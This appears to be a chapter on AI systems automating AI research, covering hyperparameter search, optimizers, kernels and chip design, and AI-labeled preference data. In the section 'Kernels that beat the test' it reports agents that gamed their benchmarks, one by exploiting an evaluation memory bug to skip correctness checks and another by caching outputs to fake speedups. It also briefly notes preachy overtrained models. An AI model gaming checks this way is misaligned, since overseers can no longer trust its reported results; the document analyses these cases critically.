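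Within weeks, researchers in Germany had tested the critics' complaint in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026). They extracted 14 hyperparameters from Karpathy's script, set a range for each, and gave nine methods 24 hours of training time each, in five-minute trials. Each method ran three times, starting from a score of about 0.991 bits per byte.

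The best classical method was TPE (tree-structured Parzen estimator). It sorts past trials into good and bad, then looks for settings that are common among the good ones and rare among the bad. Another classical method, CMA-ES, samples settings from a probability distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the settings that gave the best results.

| Method | What it could change | Bits per byte (lower is better) | Trials that ran out of memory |
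|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES with advice from Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 17% |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | All the code | 0.9770 | 5% |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 | 16% |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | All the code | 0.9814 | 12% |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 56% |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 1% |

The gap between TPE and the Opus agent is 0.0002, and each method's results varied by about ten times that from run to run. A tie is therefore a fairer reading than Ferreira and colleagues' conclusion that even the best agents fall short of classical methods. A tie is still a weak result for the agent, because it had the whole program to work with and its thinking time didn't count towards the 24 hours.

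The hybrid did best. On 30% of the trials, the language model received the state of CMA-ES and could replace its suggestion, which it nearly always did. In one such trial, run with one of the smaller models the team also tested (Qwen3.5-0.8B or 27B), the language model changed a batch size of 61 to 64, a power of two that suits the hardware, and picked an attention pattern that needed less compute. Neither fact was available to the optimizer in advance. When Qwen3.5-27B controlled 80% of the trials instead, the score worsened to 0.9902, far worse than CMA-ES alone.

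Brunzema and colleagues, mostly at Meta, also combined the two approaches by giving Claude Opus 4.8 a Bayesian optimizer as a tool. On a benchmark of neural-network tuning, the combination started well because Claude could suggest settings that tend to work, but a good classical optimizer had roughly caught up by the end. On disguised mathematical functions, where prior knowledge was no use, methods that relied on a language model to search sometimes did worse than random sampling. Without the disguise, the language models could solve some standard test functions on the first attempt, probably because the answers were in their training data.

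The balance shifts towards agents when the goal calls for new code. Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Research Arena*, adapted Karpathy's set-up to nine goals, such as the smallest model or the least memory that still reaches a required quality. Each search could run up to 100 experiments, with ten minutes of training per experiment. With Claude Opus 5, all six agent systems beat TPE on all nine goals:

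| Goal | Starting program | TPE | Six agent systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time to reach the required quality | 600 seconds | 510 seconds | 210–270 seconds |
| Tokens to reach it | 399 million | 388 million | 152–198 million |
| Parameters | 50.3 million | 26.4 million | 13.2–17.8 million |
| Peak training memory | 44.0 GiB | 5.9 GiB | 0.4–1.6 GiB |

TPE could only adjust a preset list of hyperparameters, while the agents could, for example, store one layer and use it eight times. The experiment therefore mostly measures the value of the freedom to rewrite the program. The results also depend on the model. With GPT-6 Astra, two of the six systems ended up with more parameters than TPE. Elaborate teamwork didn't reliably help, since a simple loop that tries one change at a time, much like Karpathy's, came second with both models.

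### Gains that fade in longer runs

A five- or ten-minute test favors programs that learn fast at the start. Chen and colleagues retrained six of the winning programs for an hour, and all six were ahead of the original program for much of that time. One took 30 minutes to reach a quality that the original reached in about 48. But by the end of the hour all six were behind, with between 0.9365 and 0.9765 bits per byte, compared with 0.9295 for the original.

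Much of the problem came from an ordinary hyperparameter, the learning rate. In two of the programs the team examined, it had fallen to its minimum after 24 to 27 minutes, so the model learned little from the rest of the data. The ideas themselves carried over better to longer runs. When an agent could choose from all the discoveries and adapt them for one-hour runs, it produced a model the same size as the original that scored 0.9112. That search tested its candidates at the longer length, so it could correct the learning-rate schedule.

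Keeping every change that appears to help also lets useless ones accumulate, because some appear to help only by chance and others stop helping once later changes are added. The company Prime Intellect ran agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model as quickly as possible, and then removed components one at a time to see which mattered. Its most thorough round, which also retuned some hyperparameters, saved about 20 training steps because some components had been harmful.

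Karpathy expects the leading laboratories to use swarms of agents that tune small models and try the most promising ideas on larger ones. Scaling laws and μP rely on the same procedure, but with ideas from people rather than agents.

### Anthropic's training-speed test

Anthropic measures a narrower skill each time it releases a model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains that Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again.

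| Who did the work | Speedup over the starting code |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | About 3× |
| A skilled researcher, in four to eight hours | 4× |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | About 52× |

If the original took 52 minutes, these results would cut that to about 17, 13 and 1 minutes. The goal, the measure of success and the correctness checks stay the same, so models can be compared well. The checks also distinguish this test from Karpathy's experiment, where the agent may change what the network learns as long as the score improves. This test mostly requires skill at making a specified computation run faster.

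Anthropic warns against reading the multiple as a speedup for real training runs, because it depends heavily on how much waste the starting code contains. Karpathy's agent, for example, cut nanochat's training time by only 11%, after mainly human work had already cut it by a third in five weeks. The human figure measures what a skilled person achieves within a working day, and the same person might get well past 4× in a month. Still, a rise from 3× to 52× on the same task in eleven months is strong evidence that Claude became much better at this kind of work.

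### Learning rules found by machine

Machines have also searched for new optimizers. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023), by Xiangning Chen, Chen Liang and colleagues, mostly at Google, describes an evolutionary search over short programs. The search started from AdamW, the standard optimizer, made random edits to the code, and kept the versions that trained small models best. The researchers then removed redundant steps from a winning program by hand and called the result Lion.

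Lion keeps one running average, m, for each weight w. If g is the latest slope of the loss, η the learning rate and λ a small number that shrinks the weights, each step is

w ← w − η · [sign(0.9m + 0.1g) + λw]

m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

Suppose the running average m is 0.02 and the gradient g is −0.1. The mixture is 0.018 − 0.010, or 0.008. Because this is positive, the weight goes down by η (apart from the shrinkage), and it would go down by the same amount if the mixture were 8. The running average then becomes 0.0198 − 0.001, or 0.0188. Lion stores one running average per weight and AdamW stores two, so Lion needs half as much memory for these averages.

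Google used Lion in a system that predicts clicks on search advertisements, and MosaicML trained its open language model MPT-7B with it in 2023, but Lion didn't displace AdamW. Stanford researchers carefully tuned a range of optimizers for *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) and found that Lion did about as well as AdamW. Even the fastest optimizers they tested trained models with 1.2 billion parameters only about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW, down from 1.4 times for models a tenth of that size.

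Google DeepMind went further with reinforcement learning in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Junhyuk Oh, Greg Farquhar and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025). A person normally writes the rule by which an agent learns from its rewards, but here a second neural network, the meta-network, provided the rule. It took the agent's recent actions, predictions and rewards as input and produced targets that the agent trained to match. Some of the predictions had no meaning assigned by people, so the meta-network had to learn how to use them. In an outer loop, gradient descent adjusted the meta-network to increase the rewards earned by the agents trained with it.

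DeepMind trained the meta-network with agents playing 57 Atari games, and the resulting rule beat the best human-designed rules on those games. It also beat leading methods on ProcGen, a set of 16 games not used to discover the rule, which is good evidence that the rule is general, at least among video games. DeepMind released the code, but no developer appears to have reported using the rule to train a leading language model. A language model writing long answers is a very different learner from an agent playing Atari, and the algorithms that developers describe for training such models, such as GRPO, are mostly human designs.

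The same is true of the optimizers that developers of leading models have disclosed. Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter designed AdamW in 2017 by changing how an earlier optimizer, Adam, shrinks the weights. Keller Jordan and collaborators introduced Muon in 2024. It adjusts each matrix of weights as a whole, evening out the update so that a few directions don't dominate it. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with a modified version of Muon. Karpathy's agent started from a script that already used both AdamW and Muon.

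## Kernels: Google's AlphaEvolve and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol

Kernels are much quicker to test than optimizers. A new optimizer changes what a network learns, so judging one takes a training run. For a kernel, developers usually have a slow, simple version of the same operation, so a program can compare the two outputs and time both, often within seconds. A search can test thousands of kernels this way without a person judging any of them.

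There is also a lot of kernel work to automate. Each type of chip needs its own kernels, and Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2025) estimates that an expert needs two to eight weeks to optimize one operation for one platform. New hardware arrives every 12 to 18 months and makes much of that work obsolete.

### AlphaEvolve's loop

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that improves programs by a kind of evolution, in May 2025. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain that the user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that gives any version of the program one or more scores. The system then repeats five steps:

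1. Pick a parent program from a database, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. Put these programs and their scores into a prompt.
3. Have a Gemini model propose edits, each giving the lines to replace and the new lines.
4. Apply the edits and run the evaluation function on the result.
5. Store the new program in the database with its scores.

In the third step, Gemini 2.0 Flash makes many quick suggestions, and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro makes fewer but better ones. Evaluation starts with small, easy tests so obviously broken programs don't waste much computing time.

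AlphaEvolve's database holds a varied population of programs, whereas Karpathy's autoresearch keeps only one current version. A program that scores slightly worse but works differently can still become a parent, which helps when the best program so far can't be improved much further. On two mathematical problems, results were clearly worse when Novikov and colleagues gave the models the same starting program every time instead of drawing on the population.

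### A faster kernel for training Gemini

One of the first targets was a matrix-multiplication kernel that Google uses to train Gemini on its own AI chips (TPUs). Large matrices don't fit in a chip's fastest memory, so the kernel divides them into tiles and multiplies those. Larger tiles reduce traffic to slower memory, but they may not fit, and they can waste work at the edges. For example, a matrix with 300 rows needs two tiles of 256 rows, which leaves 41% of the space empty, or three tiles of 128 rows, which leaves 22% empty. The best tile size therefore depends on the shape of the matrices and the chip.

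Google's engineers had written a heuristic, a short piece of code that picks the tile sizes for any matrix shape, and AlphaEvolve rewrote it. The team collected matrix shapes from real users of the kernel, gave AlphaEvolve half of them to optimize on actual TPUs, and kept the other half for testing. Changing the tile sizes doesn't change which numbers the kernel multiplies, so the search couldn't gain speed by making the results wrong.

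The new heuristic made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These two figures give a rough idea of how much of the training time the kernel took. If a kernel takes a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the total falls by

f × (1 − 1/s)

If "23% faster" means s = 1.23, each multiplication takes 1/1.23, or 81%, of its former time, which saves about 19%. Since f × 0.187 = 0.01, the kernel's share of training time, f, was about 5%. If Google instead meant that the kernel takes 23% less time, its share was 0.01 ÷ 0.23, or 4.3%. Rounding matters more than this choice, because a true saving in total training time anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5% would put f between about 3% and 8%. Speeding up a kernel with a 5% share can't reduce total training time by more than 5%.

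A 1% saving is still worth having on a large training run. On the larger Olmo 3 model, it would have been about half a day and $27,500, and the leading laboratories' runs are far larger. AlphaEvolve also cut engineers' work on the kernel from several months to days, according to the paper, though Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says from weeks to days.

In another experiment, AlphaEvolve edited compiler-optimized code for a model that Google runs on GPUs. It made the attention kernel 32% faster and the steps before and after that kernel 15% faster. The system tested every edit on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final code was correct for all possible inputs. These speedups are separate from the paper's best-known mathematical result, a way to multiply 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications instead of 49.

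In all these cases, people wrote the evaluation function that set the goal, the Gemini models wrote the code, and Google's staff decided what to deploy. By the definitions used so far, the code is machine-generated but not machine-judged, because the scores came from measuring running time and comparing outputs rather than from a model's judgment.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the system had gone from pilot tests to a core part of Google's infrastructure. In two days it found better policies for deciding what to keep in a cache, a task that had taken people months. Google also offers it to other companies, and the payments firm Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models.

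### GPT-5.6 Sol rewrites production kernels

OpenAI gave a language model a broader job. According to *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (July 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model, autonomously rewrote and optimized the kernels that serve its users. The model worked in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and looked for calculations that the servers could do in advance, do in parallel or skip. OpenAI had trained it to write kernels in Triton and Gluon, two GPU programming languages that the company maintains.

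This work and broader kernel advances, which OpenAI also credits to the model, cut the cost of serving by 20%, so the same budget can produce 1.25 times as many tokens. The 20% is a share of the full cost of running models for users. That makes it a much larger effect than the 1% that AlphaEvolve's heuristic took off Gemini's training time, though the two figures measure different things. OpenAI doesn't break down the 20% by kernel or say how many kernels the model rewrote. It separately reports gains from load balancing and from a redesigned draft model, a small model that speeds up the main one.

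OpenAI describes a cycle in which its staff measure the production system, find the largest inefficiencies, make changes and check that the whole system improves. It says GPT-5.6 Sol speeds up every stage. OpenAI doesn't say in the post whether a person reads each kernel before it goes into service, but it emphasizes tools for checking the model's code and names one, FpSan.

### Checking a kernel with the wrong arithmetic

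Rounding makes it harder to compare the outputs of two kernels. If a computer keeps only three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because the computer rounds 1,004 down each time, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010, because it rounds 1,008 up. A fast kernel usually adds numbers in a different order from the simple version, to share the work among thousands of threads, so its output is slightly different even when it has no bugs.

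Tests therefore allow small differences, which can conceal a real bug. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a kernel that omits a step for clipping extreme values. It may pass on some test inputs and still make the model less accurate.

FpSan, short for Floating-Point Sanitizer, gets around rounding by replacing the arithmetic. It converts each number to an integer by a fixed scrambling rule, then adds and multiplies the integers on a kind of clock. For 32-bit numbers the clock has 2³² positions. On a small clock with 16 positions, take the integers 13, 7 and 5:

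(13 + 7) + 5 = 4 + 5 = 9

13 + (7 + 5) = 13 + 12 = 9

The order no longer matters, so two correct kernels should return exactly the same result. A kernel that omits the 5 returns 4, and the mismatch is obvious. In ordinary arithmetic, an omitted term might be too small to notice, but the scrambling makes small and large numbers equally important.

FpSan also replaces the exponential function, which attention needs, with powers of a fixed integer, so that exp(x + y) still equals exp(x) × exp(y). The outputs are useless as numerical results, but comparing them shows whether two kernels do the same algebra.

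One of FpSan's developers explains the theory in cp4space's *Schanuel’s conjecture and the semantics of FPSan*. If two kernels use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and exponentials, and their inputs don't affect which instructions they run, then algebraically equivalent kernels always match. The proof assumes Schanuel's conjecture, an unsolved problem in number theory. For such kernels, a mismatch therefore indicates that they are not equivalent. A match is strong evidence of equivalence but not proof, because two different kernels could agree by chance on the inputs tested.

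Triton's *Floating-Point Sanitizer (FpSan)* documentation warns that the tool can't check rounding errors, infinities or the accuracy of functions such as square roots, and doesn't replace checking that threads wait for one another properly. A kernel that passes still needs tests with ordinary numbers.

Driscoll and colleagues go further with Volta, which proves that two kernels are equivalent for all valid inputs. It derives a formula for each kernel's output in terms of its inputs and decides whether the formulas are equal, treating the inputs as exact real numbers. It also catches data races, in which the result depends on which thread reaches memory first. Checking the formulas took less than three minutes for every kernel the team tried. But Volta works only when all sizes and memory addresses are known in advance, and it doesn't cover the producer-consumer coordination between threads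 that, according to *KernelEvolve*, arrived with Nvidia's Hopper chips.

### Meta's problem of coverage

Meta ranks advertisements with over 1,500 models, which run on chips from Nvidia and AMD and on its own chip, MTIA. Besides matrix multiplication, these models use more than 200 operations to prepare their data, such as shortening a list of the pages a user has visited. A missing kernel can be a bigger problem than a slow one, because if a chip has no kernel for one of these operations, Meta may have to run that step on separate servers. This adds 10 to 20 milliseconds to a response that should take less than 100.

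Meta's KernelEvolve searches a tree of kernels, with the starting version at the root. A language model (Claude 4.5, GPT-5 or one of Meta's own) modifies a promising kernel, using test results and notes on earlier attempts. The score is the running time of the standard version in PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, divided by the new kernel's running time. An incorrect kernel scores zero. Outside models' training data contained nothing about MTIA, Meta's chip, so Meta wrote a knowledge base on it, and the system adds relevant passages to the prompt.

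KernelEvolve produced correct kernels for all 250 problems in KernelBench, a standard benchmark, and for 160 PyTorch operations on each of the three kinds of chip, or 480 combinations. In Meta's own applications, the speedups over PyTorch ranged from 1.25 times for a retrieval step to 17 times for a normalization step on MTIA. The speedup for attention in Llama 3.1 8B was 4.6 times. Meta says the work now takes hours instead of weeks, and that the system continuously generates kernels for hundreds of models in production.

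PyTorch's general-purpose code is often slow for unusual operations, so these speedups don't measure how KernelEvolve compares with an expert who has several weeks to write a kernel. Meta describes KernelEvolve's kernels as competitive with expert work. A correct kernel is still useful for an operation that had none on MTIA, even if an expert could have written a faster one.

### Kernels that beat the test

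An automated search can produce kernels that score well only because of a mistake in the scoring. In February 2025 Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, announced an "AI CUDA Engineer", named after Nvidia's system for programming its chips, and reported that it made common operations 10 to 100 times as fast. Outsiders soon reran some of the kernels and found that one with a reported 150-fold speedup was slower than the original. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. The company apologized and revised its claims, and its researchers later released a stricter benchmark.

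Better models have not ended this problem. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes early runs in which agents reported speedups of more than 1,000 times. The benchmark kept its inputs at the same memory addresses in every repetition, so an agent wrote a kernel that saved its first answer and returned it from then on, which gave correct answers with almost no computation. The team, at Intellifusion in Shenzhen, banned this kind of caching in every agent's instructions.

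Both cases are extreme examples of a proxy score diverging from the real goal. They are also among the easier ones to catch, because anyone can rerun the code and a thousandfold speedup looks much more suspicious than a false gain of 10% would.

### Fast alone, slower in service

A genuine speedup can also disappear when a kernel is put into a full model. *FASTKERNELS* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 384 tasks from 47 kinds of model, including language, image and robotics models. It compares kernels with those used in real serving software, which are much harder to beat than PyTorch's.

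The team gave five agents 132 operations from 11 of the models to optimize on Nvidia's B200 chips, and spent 6,900 agent-hours on the experiment. It tested each kernel alone, then put each agent's successful kernels into the full models. If a model crashed or gave badly wrong outputs, the team removed the kernels responsible and tried again.

| Agent | Speedup on single operations | Speedup on fused operations | Speedup on whole layers | Models correct after removing bad kernels | Speedup of those models |
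|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. Kernel | 0.93× | 0.59× | 0.97× | 9 of 11 | 0.98× |
| Claude Code | 1.81× | 2.66× | 4.74× | 6 of 11 | 1.09× |
| KDA | 1.64× | 2.56× | 3.05× | 11 of 11 | 1.13× |
| AKO | 1.84× | 3.35× | 6.48× | 7 of 11 | 1.15× |
| Codex | 1.62× | 2.87× | 2.92× | 5 of 11 | 0.96× |

Part of the drop follows from simple arithmetic. If an operation takes 10% of a model's time, making it six times as fast saves only 8% of the total, by the formula used for Gemini. The averages for separate kernels also give rare operations the same weight as common ones.

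But many kernels failed once installed in a model. In a second version of the experiment, agents built the larger kernels on top of their own finished smaller ones. Across both versions, the team tried 110 combinations of agent and model, and only 22 ran correctly without changes. Most of the failures with a known cause were conflicts with the compiler or crashes on input shapes that the separate tests had never used. Some kernels passed every separate test but still ruined the model's output, including one that made an image generator produce only texture.

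With the second version, 80 of the whole-layer kernels were both correct and at least as fast as the production versions, up from 45 when the first version's successful kernels ran together. The best agent's full models ran 1.25 times as fast. KDA uses the same Claude model as Claude Code but adds planning and review, and all 11 of its models worked, which suggests that many of the failures are avoidable.

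Language models gained the least, with speeds within 6% of the existing kernels. OpenAI's 20% cut in serving costs seems large by comparison, but that figure includes other kernel work and starts from private code that may have had more room for improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol also worked on a system that OpenAI could measure as a whole, while the agents in this experiment got feedback from tests of individual kernels.

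Alibaba researchers built the benchmark in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) from records of what their company's servers run. It has 30 operations in 440 sizes, drawn from clusters with more than 10,000 chips. Five operations account for about 64% of the weight, so an agent can't score well by speeding up only the minor ones.

The score compares each kernel with the limit of the hardware. If an operation needs F calculations and has to move M bytes, and the chip can do P calculations and move B bytes per second, the shortest possible time is

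T = max(F ÷ P, M ÷ B)

For example, an operation might require 10¹² calculations and move 10⁹ bytes, on a chip that can do 10¹⁵ calculations and move 4 × 10¹² bytes per second. The calculations take at least 1 millisecond and moving the data takes at least 0.25 milliseconds, so the limit is 1 millisecond. A kernel that takes 5 milliseconds scores 20%.

GPT-5.5 did best of the six models tested, with a weighted score of 10.7%, and Claude Opus 4.7 came second with 5.9%. Even good kernels fall short of the theoretical limit, so the comparison with Alibaba's existing kernels is more informative. Among kernels that gave correct answers, Claude's ran at 0.99 times the speed of Alibaba's on the typical operation, and GPT-5.5's ran at 0.85 times. Some agents passed by calling existing library code instead of writing a kernel. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max was correct 84.8% of the time, but the kernels it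 wrote accounted for only 43.8% of the running time.

These scores probably understate what the models could do in practice. Yang and colleagues deliberately required FlyDSL, a programming language that hardly appears in the models' training data, and ran most of the tests on an unnamed non-Nvidia chip. In a small study, they gave agents a library of expert notes and had them repeatedly measure and revise their kernels, which then outperformed Alibaba's hand-tuned versions of both attention operations.

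### No hand-written CUDA

Luo and colleagues provide the best evidence that agents can match leading human work. They entered a 2026 contest to write kernels for FlashInfer, an open library for serving language models. Copies of Claude Opus 4.6 planned, wrote, profiled and combined the code for three kernels, using about 1.9 billion tokens. On the team's own B200 chip, the speedups over simple PyTorch versions were enormous:

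| Kernel | FlashInfer's version | The agents' version | Agents compared with FlashInfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts (each token passes through a few of many networks) | 47× | 93× | 2.0× |
| Sparse attention (each token draws on only some earlier tokens) | 10× | 181× | 17.6× |
| Choosing the tokens for sparse attention | 52× | 1,101× | 21.2× |

In the contest's official evaluation, the mixture-of-experts kernel ran at 1.71 times FlashInfer's speed, just above the 1.68 of the best entry in the track for agents with human assistance. The kernel is also 93 times as fast as another baseline, but the comparison with FlashInfer is the better measure of progress.

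The 1,101-fold speedup comes largely from a legitimate shortcut. The kernel has to choose the 2,048 most relevant tokens, but 69 of the 128 test cases had no more than 2,048 to choose from. In those cases, the agents' kernel skipped the scoring. On the longer cases, it was still between 107 and 756 times as fast as PyTorch.

"No hand-written CUDA" means that the team wrote no CUDA itself. The agents didn't create the whole mixture-of-experts kernel from scratch, though. For its largest multiplications, the kernel uses CUTLASS, Nvidia's library of kernel templates, which human kernel writers use too. In the slowest test case, these multiplications took 78% of the time.

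The team set the rules, supplied references and redirected the agents when progress stalled. The agents tended to keep making small adjustments after these stopped helping, and sometimes threw out a good change because an unrelated bug had caused a failure. Nobody on the team reviewed or edited the kernel code, so tests alone determined whether it was accepted.

This success is compatible with Oliaro and colleagues' disappointing results. The contest also tested kernels separately, and KDA and AKO, which both come from winning entries, made full models only 1.13 and 1.15 times as fast. Agents can now produce excellent kernels for a well-defined operation, but a serving system needs many kernels that work together, and tests of single kernels don't measure that.

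### From kernels to chips

AlphaEvolve has also changed a hardware design. Novikov and colleagues asked it to reduce the size and power use of an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix-multiplication unit, which engineers had already optimized heavily. AlphaEvolve found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits. TPU designers checked it, and Google included it in a chip then in development. However, the software that turns such designs into physical circuits had independently found the same saving, so the rewrite may have made no difference to the finished chip.

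By May 2026 AlphaEvolve was a regular tool in TPU design. Google DeepMind quotes its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, as saying that AlphaEvolve proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the next generation of TPUs. Google DeepMind gives no figures for the power or area saved.

Google's longest-running effort to automate chip design, AlphaChip, works on the layout instead. Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2021, in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*. A neural network places large components, mostly memory blocks, on the chip one at a time, and a conventional program then places the many small ones. The network learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward that falls as the layout gets worse:

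reward = −(wire length) − λ · (congestion) − γ · (density)

Congestion measures how crowded the wiring is, and density measures how tightly the components are packed. People choose the weights λ and γ. The reward is a proxy because engineers learn a layout's true speed and power use only after much slower steps. The researchers reported producing layouts in under six hours that were as good as or better than those of human experts. This is machine-searched design by the definitions used so far, since people specified the components and the possible positions.

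The dispute is about whether older methods would have done as well. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, led by Andrew Kahng, tried to reproduce the method and reported in 2023 that it generally did worse than a commercial tool and simulated annealing. Simulated annealing is a decades-old technique that makes random changes and gradually tightens the standard for keeping them. Critics inside Google had made a similar argument, and Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, published a detailed critique. *Nature* reviewed the paper and let it stand, with an addendum in 2024.

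Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied that the San Diego team had departed from the published method by skipping the pre-training, in which the network practices on other chip designs, and by using much less computing power. The objection is serious because learning from earlier chips is the method's main advantage over starting each layout from scratch. But Google's best evidence comes from confidential TPU designs, so outsiders can't run the older methods on them for comparison.

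Google says it has used AlphaChip's layouts in every TPU generation since 2020. That is good evidence that the layouts meet its engineers' standards, but it doesn't show whether reinforcement learning beats the best conventional tools given the same time and computing power.

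## Preference data: from human raters to Constitutional AI and Olmo 3

A program can test a kernel by running and timing it, but most requests to a chat assistant have no such test, so developers began by asking human raters to pick the better of two answers. Since 2022, language models have taken over much of the rating. Ai2 has also built 200,000 preference pairs without having any person or model compare the answers.

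### From comparisons to a reward

During reinforcement learning, a model writes far more answers than people could read. Developers therefore train a reward model on the raters' choices and let it score the new answers. The usual formula comes from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(rater prefers A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

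If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that the rater prefers A. If A scores 4 instead, the chance is 95%. The loss is again a negative logarithm, this time of the probability the formula gave to the rater's choice. In the first case, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. Training lowers the loss, which moves the scores towards agreement with the raters.

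Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford introduced in 2023, does without a separate reward model. It treats the change in an answer's probability since the start of training as the answer's score:

r(answer) = β · log(probability now ÷ probability at the start)

The constant β is often around 0.1. Suppose training has made the preferred answer 150 times as likely and the rejected one 1/150 as likely. Their scores then differ by 0.1 × (ln 150 + ln 150), or about 1, which is again a 73% preference. Factors this large are less extreme than they sound, because an answer's probability is the product of hundreds of token probabilities.

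Both methods need only a record of which answer was preferred, so a model can replace the human rater without changing the mathematics. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey, describes AI feedback as a proxy for human judgment. The developer then has to find out how closely the proxy matches human judgment and how its biases affect the trained model.

### Constitutional AI

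Anthropic made the first major attempt at this in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). It wanted an assistant that would decline harmful requests and explain why. Its previous assistant often gave evasive answers because the crowdworkers who rated its training data had rewarded evasiveness.

The team started with a model it had trained only to be helpful, using human feedback. When a user asked how to hack into a neighbor's wifi, this model named an app. The team then prompted it to identify what was harmful in its answer, and it wrote that hacking invades the neighbor's privacy and may be illegal. When prompted to rewrite the answer, it advised against hacking. The model critiqued and revised its answer four times for each of 182,831 prompts, each time using one of 16 written principles drawn at random. People had written 42,496 of the prompts, and a model had written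 the rest. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revised answers were generally less harmful. The team trained a new model on these revised answers.

In the second stage, the new model wrote two answers to each prompt. A separate model chose between them according to a principle, such as which one a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The team used this model's probabilities as labels, so a close choice could be labeled 60–40 instead of 100–0.

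These 182,831 comparisons replaced human labels for harmlessness, but humans still labeled the 135,296 helpfulness comparisons. Models therefore labeled 57% of the comparisons used to train the reward model.

Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human harm labels, and similarly helpful. The comparison somewhat favors the new method because Anthropic had told these crowdworkers to prefer answers that weren't evasive, while the human harm labels were collected earlier, without that instruction. With too much training, some models became preachy or told users "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to hostile questions.

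People wrote the 16 principles, which Bai and colleagues admit they chose in a fairly ad hoc way, and crowdworkers judged the finished models. A developer who dislikes the results can rewrite a principle and have a model relabel all the data, instead of hiring raters again.

Anthropic's current constitution, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), is much longer. It describes the values and behavior that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and lists "several Claude models" among its authors. The document is central to training, and Anthropic uses it both to create and to grade training data. It applies to Anthropic's mainline models but not to every specialized one, and it doesn't give the shares of labels made by humans and by models.

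### Human and AI feedback compared

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google isolated the effect of replacing human labels with a model's, which Anthropic's experiment hadn't done. They trained one small model on human preferences and another on labels from a larger model, PaLM 2 L, and had people compare each model's outputs with those of the model before reinforcement learning.

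| Comparison | Win rate on summaries | Win rate on helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback against the starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback against the starting model | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback against human feedback | 50% | 52% |

None of the differences between human and AI feedback in the table is statistically significant. In a separate test, people rated 88% of answers harmless from the model trained with AI feedback, 76% from the model trained with human feedback and 64% from the starting model. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. Combining the two kinds of labels did no better than using human labels alone.

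The labeling model tended to favor an answer because of its position in the prompt, so the team had it compare every pair twice, once in each order, and averaged the results. In another version, the judge scored each answer from 1 to 10 during training instead of comparing pairs. For helpful dialogue, this judge was the same model that the training started from, and people still preferred the trained model 66% of the time. A model can therefore improve by learning from its own judgments, at least on short, familiar tasks like these. The experiment didn't test whether AI feedback works as well on tasks that are difficult for the judge.

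### UltraFeedback and Tülu 3

Few open developers could afford large datasets of human ratings, so a cheap AI judge mattered most to them. For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 instructions and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 scored each of the 255,864 answers from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It compared all four answers at once and had to give reasons, which made its scoring more consistent. The scores yielded 340,025 comparison pairs.

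Cui and colleagues then tested how well a reward model trained on these scores predicted human choices in four other datasets. It was right 66.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model trained on GPT-4's labels could thus predict people's preferences fairly well, but adding human preference data to the training set raised accuracy to 71.0%. Some of that gain may have come from overlap, since three of the four tests came from the same datasets as the added human data. On the fourth, the human data made almost no difference.

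Ai2 adapted the method for *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for turning a base model into an assistant. Its 354,192 preference examples include answers from the model being trained as well as from other models, so the judge could reward or penalize that model's own answers.

### Olmo 3's preference pairs

For Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons at length before answering, Ai2 used a much simpler rule. Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, a model about a fiftieth of the size, answered the same 200,000 prompts, and the larger model's answer always counted as the preferred one.

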